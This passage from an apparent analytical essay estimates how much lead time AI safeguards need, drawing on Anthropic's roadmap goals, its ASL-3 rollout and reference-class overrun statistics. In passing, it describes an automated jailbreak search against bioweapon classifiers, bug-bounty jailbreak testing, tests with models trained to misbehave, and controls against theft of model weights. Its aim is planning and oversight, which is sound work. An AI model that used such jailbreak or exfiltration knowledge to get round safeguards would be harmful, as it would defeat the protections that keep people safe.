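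Three finished programmes are too few to estimate a distribution of the ratios. Even if they were a random sample of safety projects, there would be a one in four chance that the true median was lower than all three ratios or higher than all three. The P80 is even harder to estimate, because there would be a 51% chance that none of the three reached it. A planner would need 14 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one project beyond the P80.

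These cases aren't a random sample either. PTC and the 737 MAX are well known because people died while the work was unfinished, whereas a safety system finished on time, before anyone gets hurt, rarely attracts an investigation. The average of the three ratios is therefore probably too high a forecast for a typical safeguard.

The 41 railroads and 103 nuclear plants can't be counted as 144 independent projects, because the railroads all had the same deadlines and many of the same technical problems, and the plants had the same fault to repair. Their records are better evidence of how much sites differ within one programme than of how late the next programme will be.

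A planner should still take her percentages from the larger records of transport and software projects, but she can use these cases to check what her plan leaves out. If the plan has one round of testing, a fixed allowance for approval and no time for installation, she is probably comparing it with the wrong kind of software project. She can also check whether her lead time would be long enough at a ratio of 4.8, although nobody knows how often a safety project runs that late.

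## Have AI safeguards been finished when planned?

AI developers seem to have finished few safeguards that had a published target date, so the record is much shorter than those for railways or software. Most of it comes from Anthropic, which since February 2026 has kept a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic (2026) says that many of the goals need people from several departments, and that making a goal public should push them to work together.

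### Seven goals from one company

As of November 24, 2026, the newest entries in the Roadmap's log were from October 19, and seven goals had ended. The dates below are from Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals it has completed, changed or dropped. A goal's planned duration runs from the day Anthropic set it to its first target date.

| Goal | Date set (2026) | First target | Outcome | Overrun ratio |
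|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search for jailbreaks | February 19 | January 1, 2027 | done October 6 | 0.72 |
| Report on data retention | February 19 | April 1 | done March 29 | 0.93 |
| Launch of long-range security projects | February 19 | April 1 | done by April 2 | at most 1.02 |
| Proposals for policymakers | February 19 | July 1 | counted as done by July 8 | at most 1.05 |
| Prototype that verifies model outputs | April 2 | September 30 | done September 30 | 1.0 |
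| Extreme-security prototype, first phase | April 2 | May 15 | done September 30 | 4.2 |
| Alignment checks | February 19 | October 1 | partly met, retired October 19 | above 1.08, unfinished |

Anthropic may have started some of this work before it set the goal, in which case the true ratios are closer to 1.

Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks finished almost three months early. The company tested the system on eight questions from its bug bounty, against three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty had taken weeks to months.

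This is the best evidence in the table that research on safeguards can finish ahead of schedule. Anthropic had said in advance how it would judge success, and had been only moderately confident of succeeding. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and by October it had published only a summary. The goal covered classifiers for both chemical and biological weapons, while the comparison used only those for biological weapons. Better AI models may also have helped with the automation, so the progress that brings a threat closer may speed up some safeguards too.

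The extreme-security prototype had the longest delay. Anthropic planned to finish the first phase, an inventory and cost analysis, in 43 days. Ten days before it was due, the company moved the date to September 30 because it judged that the same people would do more for safety by working on a broad programme of ordinary security improvements. After early discussions, it also doubted that isolated networks were feasible in the next one or two years, although by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

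Anthropic chose to do something else first, which may have been the right choice, so the ratio of 4.2 doesn't mean that the work was four times as hard as the company had expected. The result still came four and a half months later than first planned, and without the physical controls. Measured against the revised date, the project was exactly on time, so the ratio depends, as with railways, on which plan counts as the original.

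Anthropic finished its prototype for verifying model outputs on time. The prototype checks that an output came from a particular set of model weights, which would help to detect an attacker who had tampered with a model. Anthropic went further than it had promised by extending the signing of outputs to all its internal traffic, which revealed one harmless fault. It also stopped calling the technique "provable inference", because it had decided that a strict proof was only one of several ways to get enough assurance. Its published description is too short to show whether that was a sensible correction or a lower standard.

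The other three completed goals were met within about a week of their planned dates. All three called for documents or decisions rather than working protections. One was a report on data retention, which Anthropic finished three days early. Anthropic lets many customers use its models without storing their data, which makes misuse harder to detect. After the report, it had about six weeks to publish a follow-up goal or announce that it would not set one, and on May 5 it announced that it would not. It had started a major project on data retention for certain future models and expected its internal processes to move the work forward. Anthropic met both deadlines but has given no public date for improving data retention.

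### The goal that Anthropic retired

The alignment goal was about checking that Anthropic's Claude models behave according to Claude's Constitution, the company's published document of principles. The goal was due on October 1, and Anthropic retired it on October 19 and reported on each part.

It had kept the public Constitution up to date and made *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, a regular part of its alignment assessments. It had reviewed a sample of its training data for conflicts with the Constitution, but stopped doing so routinely because the reviews found nothing that existing checks had missed. It had also tested its arguments for the models' alignment against models deliberately trained to misbehave, though "not as extensively as we had intended".

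Only the last of these is clearly unfinished work. Dropping a check that finds nothing is reasonable, and a later rerun again found nothing. But the goal is left unfinished whether a team stops a check because it is useless or because it has run out of time, and outsiders have only the team's explanation to tell them which happened. Anthropic acknowledges this difference in the Roadmap, where it says it will try to avoid making goals less ambitious merely because it cannot carry them out.

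The shortfall also came in work that Anthropic had been more confident about. In February the company had high confidence in the parts of its alignment assessments that did not involve interpretability, and only moderate confidence in the parts that did. By its own account, interpretability became an important part of the assessments. The extra testing of its alignment arguments, which could mostly go ahead without interpretability, fell short. One case is weak evidence of how accurate Anthropic's confidence ratings are, but it fits the research on stated certainty, in which people who felt sure of a date often missed it.

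Anthropic also changed a deadline within this goal while the goal was still open. It had promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July it changed this to 90 days after it deploys a model trained on the new text, and called the change a clarification. If it rewrote the Constitution on January 1 and deployed a model trained on the new version on June 1, the public update would be due at the start of April under the first wording and at the end of August under the second. A change like this can make a late update count as on time, though nothing suggests that Anthropic needed the extra time.

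### Why the ratios look better than they should

A retired goal is a censored observation, like a cancelled software project. Nobody knows how long it would have taken, only that the ratio would have been above 1.08. Leaving it out changes the result a lot.

Without the alignment goal, the six remaining ratios are 0.72, 0.93, 1.0, 1.02, 1.05 and 4.2. Five of the six are no higher than 1.05, so the P80 appears to be 1.05, and a planner might conclude that a 5% allowance is enough. She would get the same answer if she counted the retired goal as a success. If she keeps it as an unfinished goal, those five ratios are only 71% of the seven, so the P80 is the sixth value. She knows almost nothing about that value except that it lies between 1.08 and 4.2. The median barely changes, from 1.01 to 1.02.

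Even a complete set of seven goals would be too few to estimate the P80 reliably, because if the goals were independent, there would still be a 21% chance that none of them exceeded the true P80. The goals also weren't independent, since Anthropic delayed the extreme-security prototype to speed up another goal on the list.

Short projects are also overrepresented in the table. The Roadmap is less than a year old, so a goal due in January 2027 appears only if it finished early, as the automated search for jailbreaks did. Two other goals with that target date are missing because they were still open in October: a system that investigates cyberattacks with little or no human help, and a central, AI-searched record of Anthropic's critical development work. The broad programme of security improvements is due in July 2027. If all three run late, Anthropic's record of finishing on time will look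 much worse in a year.

The open goals are hard to judge because some have flexible criteria for completion. Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements in its security programme. If the list had 50 items and 40 counted as a strong majority, the company could finish on time with the ten hardest items undone. In October it also expanded the programme by adding goals on the physical security of data centres and on the security of its computing platform. Anthropic has also promised to publish, by January 15, 2027, either a policy proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one, so it can hardly miss that goal unless it publishes nothing.

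Anthropic chooses the goals, sets the dates and judges the results. It also removes some details from the public version to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers. Its employees, its board and the trust that oversees it can read the full text, but outsiders cannot compare everything it promised with everything it delivered. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the delay, the missing physical controls and the incomplete alignment tests, which made the table possible.

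A goal can also be met on schedule but after the capability it was meant for has arrived. In February Anthropic thought that AI systems might fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expected to have achieved most of its goals by then, including the central record of development work. On November 10, 2026, 52 days before that record was due, Anthropic stated in a filing that it had met its automated-research threshold. Finishing the record exactly on schedule, an overrun ratio of 1.0, would not have closed this gap. The gap may matter less than it seems, because the filing relied on what Anthropic expected of future models.

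### How Anthropic built its ASL-3 protections

The most important safeguard that Anthropic has finished predates the Roadmap. The company groups its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 is for models that might help a novice make weapons capable of mass casualties. It has a deployment standard, which covers misuse, and a security standard, which covers theft of the model weights.

Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 on October 15, 2024, calling them non-binding and giving no finishing date. It switched the protections on about seven months later, on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. An overrun ratio can't be calculated without a planned date, but the case still gives some idea of how such work gets finished.

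According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was safely below the threshold for helping novices make weapons but had improved on related tasks. The company then decided to give its next most advanced model Level 3 protections whether or not tests showed they were necessary, because it wanted to be ready early and expected to need several rounds of improvement.

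Because the team started early, it could test the classifiers on an already finished model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Before the launch, Anthropic ran a bug bounty in which outsiders attacked the classifiers on that model. This and other tests revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company found ways to fix them. A team that waits for the dangerous model before testing has to do all this between the end of training and the release.

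Writing the classifiers was only part of the job. Engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers, limit the extra computing cost, and adapt those systems as the classifiers changed. Other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, and decide who should get an exemption. Partners that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. Many of the people involved had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. The official responsible for the policy met regularly with the departments to coordinate the work.

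Anthropic credits its policy with making this happen. That is plausible, since a written requirement gave busy departments a reason to help, but it is hard to test because nobody can observe how quickly the company would have finished without one. Planners can still learn from the list of tasks that a schedule covering only the building and testing of a classifier leaves out most of the departments whose delays could hold up the classifier.

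### What was ready on the day

Anthropic's protections did not at first cover every kind of weapon in the threshold. The classifiers dealt only with biological weapons, and Anthropic was considering whether to extend them to some of the others. Biological weapons may well have been the right place to start, and the company was open about the limit. For a planner, however, the finishing date applies only to the first part of the safeguard, because the classifiers did not yet cover chemical weapons.

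Security was also partly unfinished. Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to model weights, but it described one important control, a limit on how fast data can leave its secure systems, as "preliminary". Such a limit slows theft because model weights are very large files. Stealing a hypothetical one-terabyte set of weights would take less than three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but more than 11 days at one megabyte a second, which would give the company much more time to notice. Anthropic expected to reach limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, but had not yet done so.

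The safeguards were working on the day Anthropic released Opus 4, perhaps before anyone needed them. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold, only that it could no longer rule this out. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The safeguards were ready in time partly because Anthropic had started work on them early and partly because it controlled the release date.

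### Did Anthropic lower the security standard to meet it?

The deployment work had the fairly clear aim of making it hard to find a jailbreak that works reliably on dangerous questions. People at Anthropic disagreed about what the security standard required, and so about whether the security work was finished. Some thought that even a technically skilled employee with permission to use the weights should be unable to steal them, which was probably unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not require protection against such employees, in which case Anthropic probably met it even without the limits on outgoing data.

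On May 14, 2025, eight days before the release, Anthropic changed the wording of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers the standard had to stop. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and defined them as people who have or can request access to the systems that process model weights.

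Critics accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its security standard at the last minute. They suspected that the security it had ready met the new standard but not the old one, because otherwise the company would have had little reason to make the change. They also argued that the change might be large, since nobody outside the company knew how many employees had this kind of access. Criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a system that cannot resist its own staff may not resist organised crime either.

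Anthropic called the change a minor revision, arguing that the dangers ASL-3 addresses don't call for protection against such insiders. The weapons threat, for example, involved large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which is a different problem from one skilled employee stealing the weights. The critics replied that thieves may want a valuable model for other reasons and then let it spread, and that the standard also had to cover models able to automate some AI research.

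Anthropic's argument is a reasonable defence of the new standard, at least for biological weapons, but it doesn't explain the timing. If the threat had never required protection against these insiders, the company could have said so months earlier. Still, the timing does not prove that the work was late. Anthropic may have noticed the problem with the wording only when it checked its security against the policy just before release, or it may have had temporary measures that met the old standard but were too costly to keep. A dated internal assessment against the earlier wording would show which explanation is right.

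If the critics are right, this was a scope cut, and the safeguard as first specified was not finished on May 22. A record of finishing dates would still list the security standard as completed on the day of release.

The standard's meaning remained in dispute after the change. Habryka later argued on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic was probably still not meeting it. Anthropic had promised in its policy to protect against corporate espionage teams, but its models run in data centres owned by Google, Amazon and Microsoft. He thought an executive at one of these companies could give such a team access to the machines. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the ASL-3 protections applied in cloud data centres too. He and his colleague Holden Karnofsky also said the May change had put this kind of attack outside the standard.

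That answer holds only if people at other companies can count as insiders. Habryka thought almost nobody would read the policy that way. He estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he and others had expected the policy to exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that so many people at the partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with that authorisation. He asked around but could not find out why the policy referred more broadly to access to the systems, and he said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version.

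Habryka thought theft by a cloud company was unlikely, and Karnofsky thought it even less likely, so the practical risk may have been small. The disagreement matters more for planning. Months after Anthropic had declared the standard met, someone who had advised it on the policy was unsure why a key definition was worded as it was. A team cannot estimate how long it will take to meet a requirement that its own company interprets in several ways, and nobody can say afterwards how late the team was.

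### Promises tied to an event

Some safeguard promises fall due when something else happens rather than on a set date. In September 2023, Anthropic committed to define ASL-4, the next level of protection, by the time it reached ASL-3. On the day Opus 4 came out, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had not done so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4.

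Both sides were partly right. The May 2025 policy does describe the capabilities that would call for more than ASL-3, such as substantial help for a state weapons programme. But Obsolete pointed out that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests for whether a model was nearing the next level, which the policy lacked. Anthropic had dropped that part of the promise on March 31, 2025, about seven weeks before it fell due. It said that capabilities do not come in neat levels, so the rule added needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

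A promise withdrawn before its deadline will not appear in any list of missed dates, so it belongs with the retired goals. The reason Anthropic gave may be good, but anyone relying on those tests for early warning still did not have them.

Anthropic also changed a deadline after missing it. Its first policy required a round of dangerous-capability tests every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished the latest round three days late, a ratio of actual to planned time of about 1.03. It said the extra days had improved the tests, and it extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed work. Under the new limit, the same tests would have been almost three months early. The delay was trivial, and the reason is believable because hurried tests can miss a dangerous ability. But if a developer extends its deadlines whenever they prove too tight, its later record will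 look punctual even if its forecasts are no better.

### What is known about other developers

There is much less data on other companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies for handling severe AI risks, and four more joined later. In December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies, so at least eight of the twenty companies had not published one about 19 months after the first sixteen agreed to. A study of delays should count the missing policies as unfinished, because measuring only the published ones would leave out the slowest companies.

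Publishing a policy is also much easier than building what it describes. METR found that all twelve policies describe measures against misuse, but a company can write that it will block dangerous requests long before it has a classifier that can block them.

Reports about other companies give some evidence of what happens to safety work when a release is close. Obsolete reported that Google DeepMind did not publish a safety report for its flagship model until weeks after the release, and that the first version, in April 2025, had few details. It also cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. If the second report is right, OpenAI's testing could still appear on schedule in a table of overrun ratios, because a team that plans for a few days and takes a few days has a ratio of 1.0. The ratio does not measure whether those few days were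 enough to find dangerous behaviour.

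## How much more lead time do overruns require?

A planner can take the typical overrun and its spread from a reference class, and the typical arrival date and its spread from a forecast of AI progress. She can use these figures to estimate the chance that a safeguard will be ready in time, or to work out how much lead time she needs for the chance she wants.

### The chance of being ready

Suppose the dangerous capability arrives *C* months from now. A team starts work today on a safeguard that it plans to finish in *d* months, but the work takes *d* × *R* months, where *R* is the overrun ratio. The safeguard is ready in time if *d* × *R* is at most *C*.

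Nobody knows *C* or *R* in advance. If each follows a log-normal distribution, its median and its *log spread* (the standard deviation of its natural logarithm) are enough to describe it.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *c* | median number of months until the capability arrives |
| *s* | log spread of the arrival time |
| *d* | planned duration of the safeguard work, in months |
| *m* | median overrun ratio (the bias) |
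| *r* | log spread of the overrun ratio |

With a log spread of 0.4, the true value has about a two in three chance of lying within a factor of 1.5 of the median. For a capability with a median arrival of 24 months, that range runs roughly from month 16 to month 36.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the safeguard is ready in time if ln *C* − ln *R* is at least ln *d*. Both logarithms follow bell curves, and the difference between two independent bell-curve quantities follows one too. Its average is ln *c* − ln *m*, and its standard deviation is √(*s*² + *r*²). The chance of being ready is therefore

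Φ[(ln *c* − ln *d* − ln *m*) / √(*s*² + *r*²)].

Φ stands for the share of a standard bell curve below the number in brackets. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(0.84) is 80% and Φ(1.28) is 90%. The top of the fraction measures how far the typical finish comes before the typical arrival, and the bottom measures the combined uncertainty about the two dates. The formula assumes the dates are independent, which may not be true.

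Structural engineers use the same mathematics to decide whether a part will hold. Auburn University's *Interference Theory for Stress and Strength* defines the reliability of a component as the chance that its strength exceeds the stress on it, and calls the ratio of strength to stress the factor of safety. Here, strength corresponds to the time until the capability arrives, and stress to the time the work takes. An engineering note, *Bivariate Lognormal Probability Distribution* (1984), gives a procedure for log-normal loads and resistances, including correlated ones. Engineers can break many samples of the same steel to measure how much its strength varies, but a capability arrives only once, so *s* is always partly a judgment.

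### What a 90 percent target costs

Take a median arrival of 24 months, a log spread of 0.4, and a planner who wants a 90% chance of being ready. The longest plan she can accept is

*d* = *c* / (*m* × e^(1.28 × √(*s*² + *r*²))).

The table gives the result for four assumptions about the work. The last column shows the chance of success for the 12-month safeguard in the earlier example, with arrival forecast in 24 months.

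| How long the work takes | *m* | *r* | Longest plan | Lead time per planned month | Chance that a 12-month plan is ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly as planned | 1 | 0 | 14.4 months | 1.67 months | 96% |
| Always 1.25 times the plan | 1.25 | 0 | 11.5 months | 2.09 months | 88% |
| Typically 1.25 times, but it varies | 1.25 | 0.4 | 9.3 months | 2.58 months | 80% |
| Typically 1.8 times, and it varies more | 1.8 | 0.5 | 5.9 months | 4.09 months | 57% |

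Even if the work can't run late, the planner can use only 14.4 of the 24 months, because the capability may come early. Allowing for overruns cuts that to 9.3 months in the third row and 5.9 in the fourth, an illustrative class with an average ratio of about 2, like the Landmark software projects.

The lead time per planned month does not depend on *c*, so it applies to any forecast with the same log spread. A project planned to take 12 months needs to start 20, 25, 31 or 49 months before the forecast arrival, depending on the case.

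In the third row, bias and spread add similar amounts to the lead time. A median ratio of 1.25 adds 25%, and the variation around it adds another 24%. If the capability date is much less certain, with *s* at 0.8, the same variation in the work adds only 13%, because the uncertainty about the capability date already dominates. The bias still adds 25%, so even a developer who thinks AI forecasts are nearly worthless has good reason to correct its schedules for typical lateness.

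The simpler rule from the beginning only requires the P80 finish to come no later than the P20 arrival. By the formula, a planner who follows it has about an 88% chance of success if the two log spreads are equal, and an 80% chance if only one of the dates is uncertain. The 88% is higher than the 64% (80% of 80%) she might expect, because a late safeguard often still comes before a capability that is also late.

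A developer has to decide how much risk to accept, and higher targets quickly become expensive:

| Chance wanted | Work certain | *m* = 1.25, *r* = 0.4 | *m* = 1.8, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 4.7 | 8.0 |

*Months of lead time per planned month, with s = 0.4.*

### How the tail changes the answer

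The bottom row of that table is the least reliable, because it assumes that a log-normal distribution still fits the most delayed projects. If *r* is 0.5, the P99 of a log-normal overrun ratio is about 1.7 times its P90. With a power law, the P99 is 10^(1/*k*) times the P90, where *k* is one less than the exponent *α* in the earlier formula for IT costs. That is 3.2 times the P90 if *k* is 2, and ten times if *k* is 1.

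For IT schedules, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found an *α* of 3.3 and so a *k* of 2.3, which makes the ratio of the P99 to the P90 about 2.7. The ratio is 4.2 for the amount of work (*k* = 1.6), which they measured in only 158 projects, and 5.9 for costs (*k* = 1.3). Mistaking *α* for *k* would give a ratio of 2.0 for schedules.

The choice of distribution matters much less for a 90% target than for a 99% target. In the Department for Transport's update, 1,318 IT projects from many countries had a median schedule overrun of zero and a P80 of 58%. For a 12-month plan, a log-normal with that median and P80 gives a P90 of 24 months. Joining the same P80 to the power-law tail that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found gives 26 months. At the P99, however, the log-normal gives 42 months and the power law 70. A planner with a 90% target can reasonably use the log-normal, but one with a 99% target needs data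 on projects so rare that most reference classes contain only a few.

Allowing enough time for the worst 1% may also be impractical. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, Flyvbjerg and Gardner think it is too expensive to add 200% or 300% to an estimate. They suggest that planners look for the most likely causes of extreme overruns and deal with them in advance. For a safeguard, this could mean arranging a second supplier.

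The advice is sensible, but Cantarelli and colleagues point out that nobody can say how many risks a planner has to deal with before she can reduce an uplift from, for example, 60% to 40%. A prudent planner would probably keep the full allowance until her own finished projects show that the precautions work, and treat any reduction in the tail as a bonus.

### When several safeguards must all be ready

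A dangerous model often needs more than one safeguard. Anthropic's ASL-3, for example, had one standard against misuse and another against theft. If three independent safeguards each have a 90% chance of being finished by a fixed date, the chance that all three will be finished by then is 0.9³, or about 73%. To raise that to 90%, each safeguard would need about a 96.5% chance.

Schedulers call this problem *merge bias*. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of a building that can open only after separate tests of its plumbing and electrics. If each test has a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both will is 36%, and a third such test cuts it to 22%. A project can therefore be likely to finish late even when each team honestly reports that it will probably finish on time.

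GAO found a much larger case in the schedule for building a US Coast Guard ship. The preliminary delivery milestone had 57 tasks leading into it and was already five days behind. The schedule had 3,920 activities left, but a management review had identified only one risk.

The chance that all three safeguards are ready in time is slightly higher than 73% when the deadline is the arrival of a capability rather than a fixed date, because a late arrival gives all three more time. If each has a 90% chance of beating the capability, with *s* and *r* both at 0.4, the chance that all three do is about 78%. Raising that to 90% increases the lead time from 2.6 to about 3.3 months per planned month (with *m* still at 1.25). Three 12-month projects running side by side would then need 40 months instead of 31.

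This assumes that the three overruns are independent. If the same engineers work on all three safeguards, a delay in one may hold up the others, and the safeguards then tend to be late together. The chance of having all three ready would be higher than 78%, though each would probably run later than with its own team.

The lead time needed also depends on whether a developer needs every safeguard or only one. If any one of three layers would stop an attacker, and each has an independent 90% chance of being ready, the chance that at least one is ready is 99.9%. But a classifier doesn't protect stolen weights, so misuse protection and security can't replace each other. A planner should count two safeguards as backups for each other only if testers have shown that each works alone.

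### Which past projects resemble which safeguard?

A reference class can include projects on different subjects from the new one. In its 2004 guidance, the Department for Transport grouped schemes whose risk of cost overruns it could treat as "statistically similar". For a safeguard, a useful reference class would be past work that ran late for similar reasons.

The next table applies the same calculation to several records from earlier sections. It derives each record's log spread from its median and P80, assuming a log-normal distribution fits. The last column again uses a 90% target and *s* = 0.4.

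| Reference class | *m* | *r* | Lead time per planned month |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT projects, all countries | 1.00 | 0.54 | 2.4 |
| IT projects, Britain | 1.51 | 0.55 | 3.6 |
| Landmark software | about 1.7 | about 0.55 | 4.1 |
| Railways | 1.20 | 0.35 | 2.4 |
| Buildings | 1.05 | 0.56 | 2.5 |

Railways and international IT projects need the same lead time for different reasons. The railways typically finished late but their overruns varied less, while the typical IT project finished on time but overruns varied widely.

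**Software safeguards** include classifiers, monitoring and the logging of AI development work. IT projects are the natural class to compare them with, but the three software rows differ a lot. The British row covers only 36 projects, which ran 51% late at the median, although the larger British sample for costs was on budget at the median. The 36 projects exceed Oxford Global Projects' minimum of 20, which gives a British team a reason to use this row. An American developer has less reason to use it, since most of the international IT cost data come from North America.

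How the team set its date is probably a better guide. The international figure of 2.4 is a reasonable starting point if the date is a commitment, but the Landmark figure of 4.1 is safer if it is a target, such as a launch date. Even 4.1 may be too low, because the public Landmark data leave out cancelled projects, as The Shape of Code notes.

None of these classes includes much deliberate attack on the finished product. A planner should therefore include time for the expected rounds of red-teaming in the planned duration before multiplying it. If the building work takes eight months and she expects two four-month rounds of testing and repair, *d* is 16 months. With a multiplier of 2.4, she needs about 38 months of lead time, compared with 19 if she counted only the building work.

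**Installation at many sites** includes adding security controls to every data centre, or running a classifier on each partner's platform. Railways are a better match for this work because it depends on many organisations and on old equipment. Positive train control is an even closer match, but it is a single programme. If every project of this kind took 1.7 times as long as planned, as that one did, the lead time would be 2.8 months per planned month. For new physical protection at a data centre, the figures for buildings are the obvious choice.

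**Open research**, such as work on a method for detecting whether a model is hiding its aims, has no good reference class. Nobody knows at the start which approach will work. The most cautious row in the earlier example, with *m* at 1.8 and *r* at 0.5, is a reasonable guess, though no data on research projects support it. The planner can also test her plan against the 737 MAX ratio of 4.8. If the forecast arrival is 24 months away, that ratio would limit her to a three-month plan.

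The formula doesn't account for the chance that research fails completely. With the earlier correction for cancelled projects, a 5% chance of failure raises the cautious figure from 4.1 to 5.1 months per planned month. If that chance is 10% or more, no lead time is long enough, and the planner would do better to start a second approach than to start the first one earlier.

### Are AI safeguards too new to compare?

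The record of railways or payroll systems can be relevant to a safety team even if nobody has built its safeguard before. Teams often believe that their projects are unique, and they are often wrong. *The uniqueness trap*, which draws on research into more than 1,300 projects, reports that few if any were really unique. Managers who believed that theirs was unique saw nothing to learn from others and underestimated the risk.

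That is a good reason to distrust the feeling of being unique, but AI safeguards may be among the exceptions. Flyvbjerg has also argued that the outside view helps most with non-routine projects. As Cantarelli and colleagues quote him, he means projects that managers in a particular place or organisation have never attempted. A city building its first metro fits this definition and can look to dozens of other cities that have built one, but for some safeguards no other organisation has a finished example to compare with.

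Fusion power has the same difficulty, because nobody has built a fusion power plant. Brown, Lux and Cowan, whose work Cantarelli and colleagues review, therefore recommend comparing it with non-fusion projects that were as novel and complex. This is the best available approach for AI safeguards too, although nobody can check it until some fusion plants are finished.

A stronger objection is that comparison with past projects is rigorous only for work that is not very unusual. Winch, whom Cantarelli and colleagues also cite, makes this argument and adds that planners need a way to measure how unusual a project is. Others argue that past data can measure risks but not "unknown unknowns". This seems partly right. Recorded overruns already include the effects of past surprises, so they allow for future ones that are about as bad. But a new AI model might defeat the whole approach behind a safeguard,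 and it is hard to think of a railway project that faced anything similar.

If this objection is correct, safety work needs more lead time. A team that rejects every reference class still has to choose values for *m* and *r*. If it uses its plan uncorrected, it has chosen *m* = 1 and *r* = 0, which assumes that this unprecedented project will go exactly as planned.

*The uniqueness trap* suggests another approach, breaking the project into parts that have precedents. Suppose a 12-month plan has three months of research, six of software work and three of installation, one after the other. If research delays match the cautious class, software delays match the international IT record and installation delays match the railway record, the project typically takes about 16 months. For a 90% chance of finishing in time, the planner needs about 31 months of lead time if the delays are independent,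 and about 34 if all three parts tend to run late together. These two figures are close, so she doesn't need to know exactly how the delays are related. But she does need a complete list of parts, because the total leaves out the time for any part she forgets, however cautious her estimates for the other parts are.

A developer's own record should gradually replace these borrowed reference classes. Cantarelli and colleagues describe Bayesian methods that start with a forecast from the reference class and adjust it as evidence about the project comes in. In one study of simulated decisions, combining the two gave smaller errors than either alone.

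A simple version gives a team's own record the weight

*n* × *t*² / (*n* × *t*² + *r*²),

where *n* is the number of safeguards it has finished and *t* is the log spread between the typical ratios of different teams. Suppose the class has a median ratio of 1.0 and an *r* of 0.54, and a team's last four safeguards typically took 1.5 times as long as planned. If *t* is 0.25, which is a guess, their record gets a weight of 46%, and the team should plan with a median of about 1.2. Four projects are thus enough to change the estimate but not to ignore everyone else's experience. Anthropic's seven ended goals should count for less than seven here, because three of them called for documents or decisions.

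### How to avoid correcting twice

A planner who applies these figures to a date that already includes an allowance for overruns will ask for too much time. Cantarelli and colleagues report that Peter Love and his colleagues have called reference-class forecasting a "contingency on a contingency" for this reason. In its update, the Department for Transport tells planners to apply its cost uplifts only to the base estimate, which includes no money for risk.

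Published delays are measured from the planned opening date, including any slack, so a planner applying this rule to a schedule should leave ordinary slack in. Suppose a team expects ten months of work, adds two months of ordinary slack and announces 12 months. The planner should multiply the 12 months. If she removes the slack first, she will ask for 17% too little time. But if the team has already extended its schedule to 15 months because of past overruns, she should still multiply the 12 months. Otherwise she would correct for the same delays twice and ask for 25% too much time.

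The cost data differ in whether they include contingency. Oxford Global Projects removed it from its estimates, whereas Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that the IT budgets in their study typically included a little, up to 15%.

The lead time also depends on how likely the project is to finish by its planned date. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* describes using a simulation to plot the chance of finishing by each date. In one construction project, the simulated chance of finishing by December 14, 2011 was between 5 and 10 percent. If *r* is 0.4 and the planned date has a 10 percent chance of being met (the P10), the median ratio *m* is 1.67. If the date has an 80 percent chance (the P80), *m* is 0.71, because the typical project would finish early. In the P80 case, a 12-month plan needs about 18 months of lead time instead of the 31 in the earlier example.

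She should accept a P80 like this only if it comes from the record of finished projects. A P80 based on the team's own ranges is probably too optimistic, because people's ranges are usually too narrow. According to the update, a large gap between the team's risk analysis and the reference class is a sign that the team may not have understood its risks.

Special allowances can also count the same delay twice. The UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance* recommends starting from past or similar projects and then adjusting for what is unique about the new one. Many railways had trouble with suppliers, so the railway figures already include an average amount of it. A planner who uses them should add time for suppliers only if she expects more trouble than a typical railway had.

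Cantarelli and colleagues cite several studies warning that a project's sponsors may lower their first estimate if they know that someone will raise it later. If a team cuts its honest estimate from 12 months to 9 because it expects a 25% uplift, the corrected plan is just over 11 months, which is still shorter than the honest estimate. Keeping a record of the team's estimates before the uplift makes this easier to detect, because the ratio of actual to estimated time will then rise from one project to the next.

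The planner can make the same mistake with the capability forecast. A cautious forecaster might give her the P20 arrival date, month 17 in the example, without saying it is not the median. If she then uses 17 as *c* and keeps *s* at 0.4, she allows for an early arrival twice. With *m* at 1.25 and *r* at 0.4, her longest plan drops from 9.3 months to 6.6, and she may reject a safeguard she had time to build.

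## Do the two dates move together?

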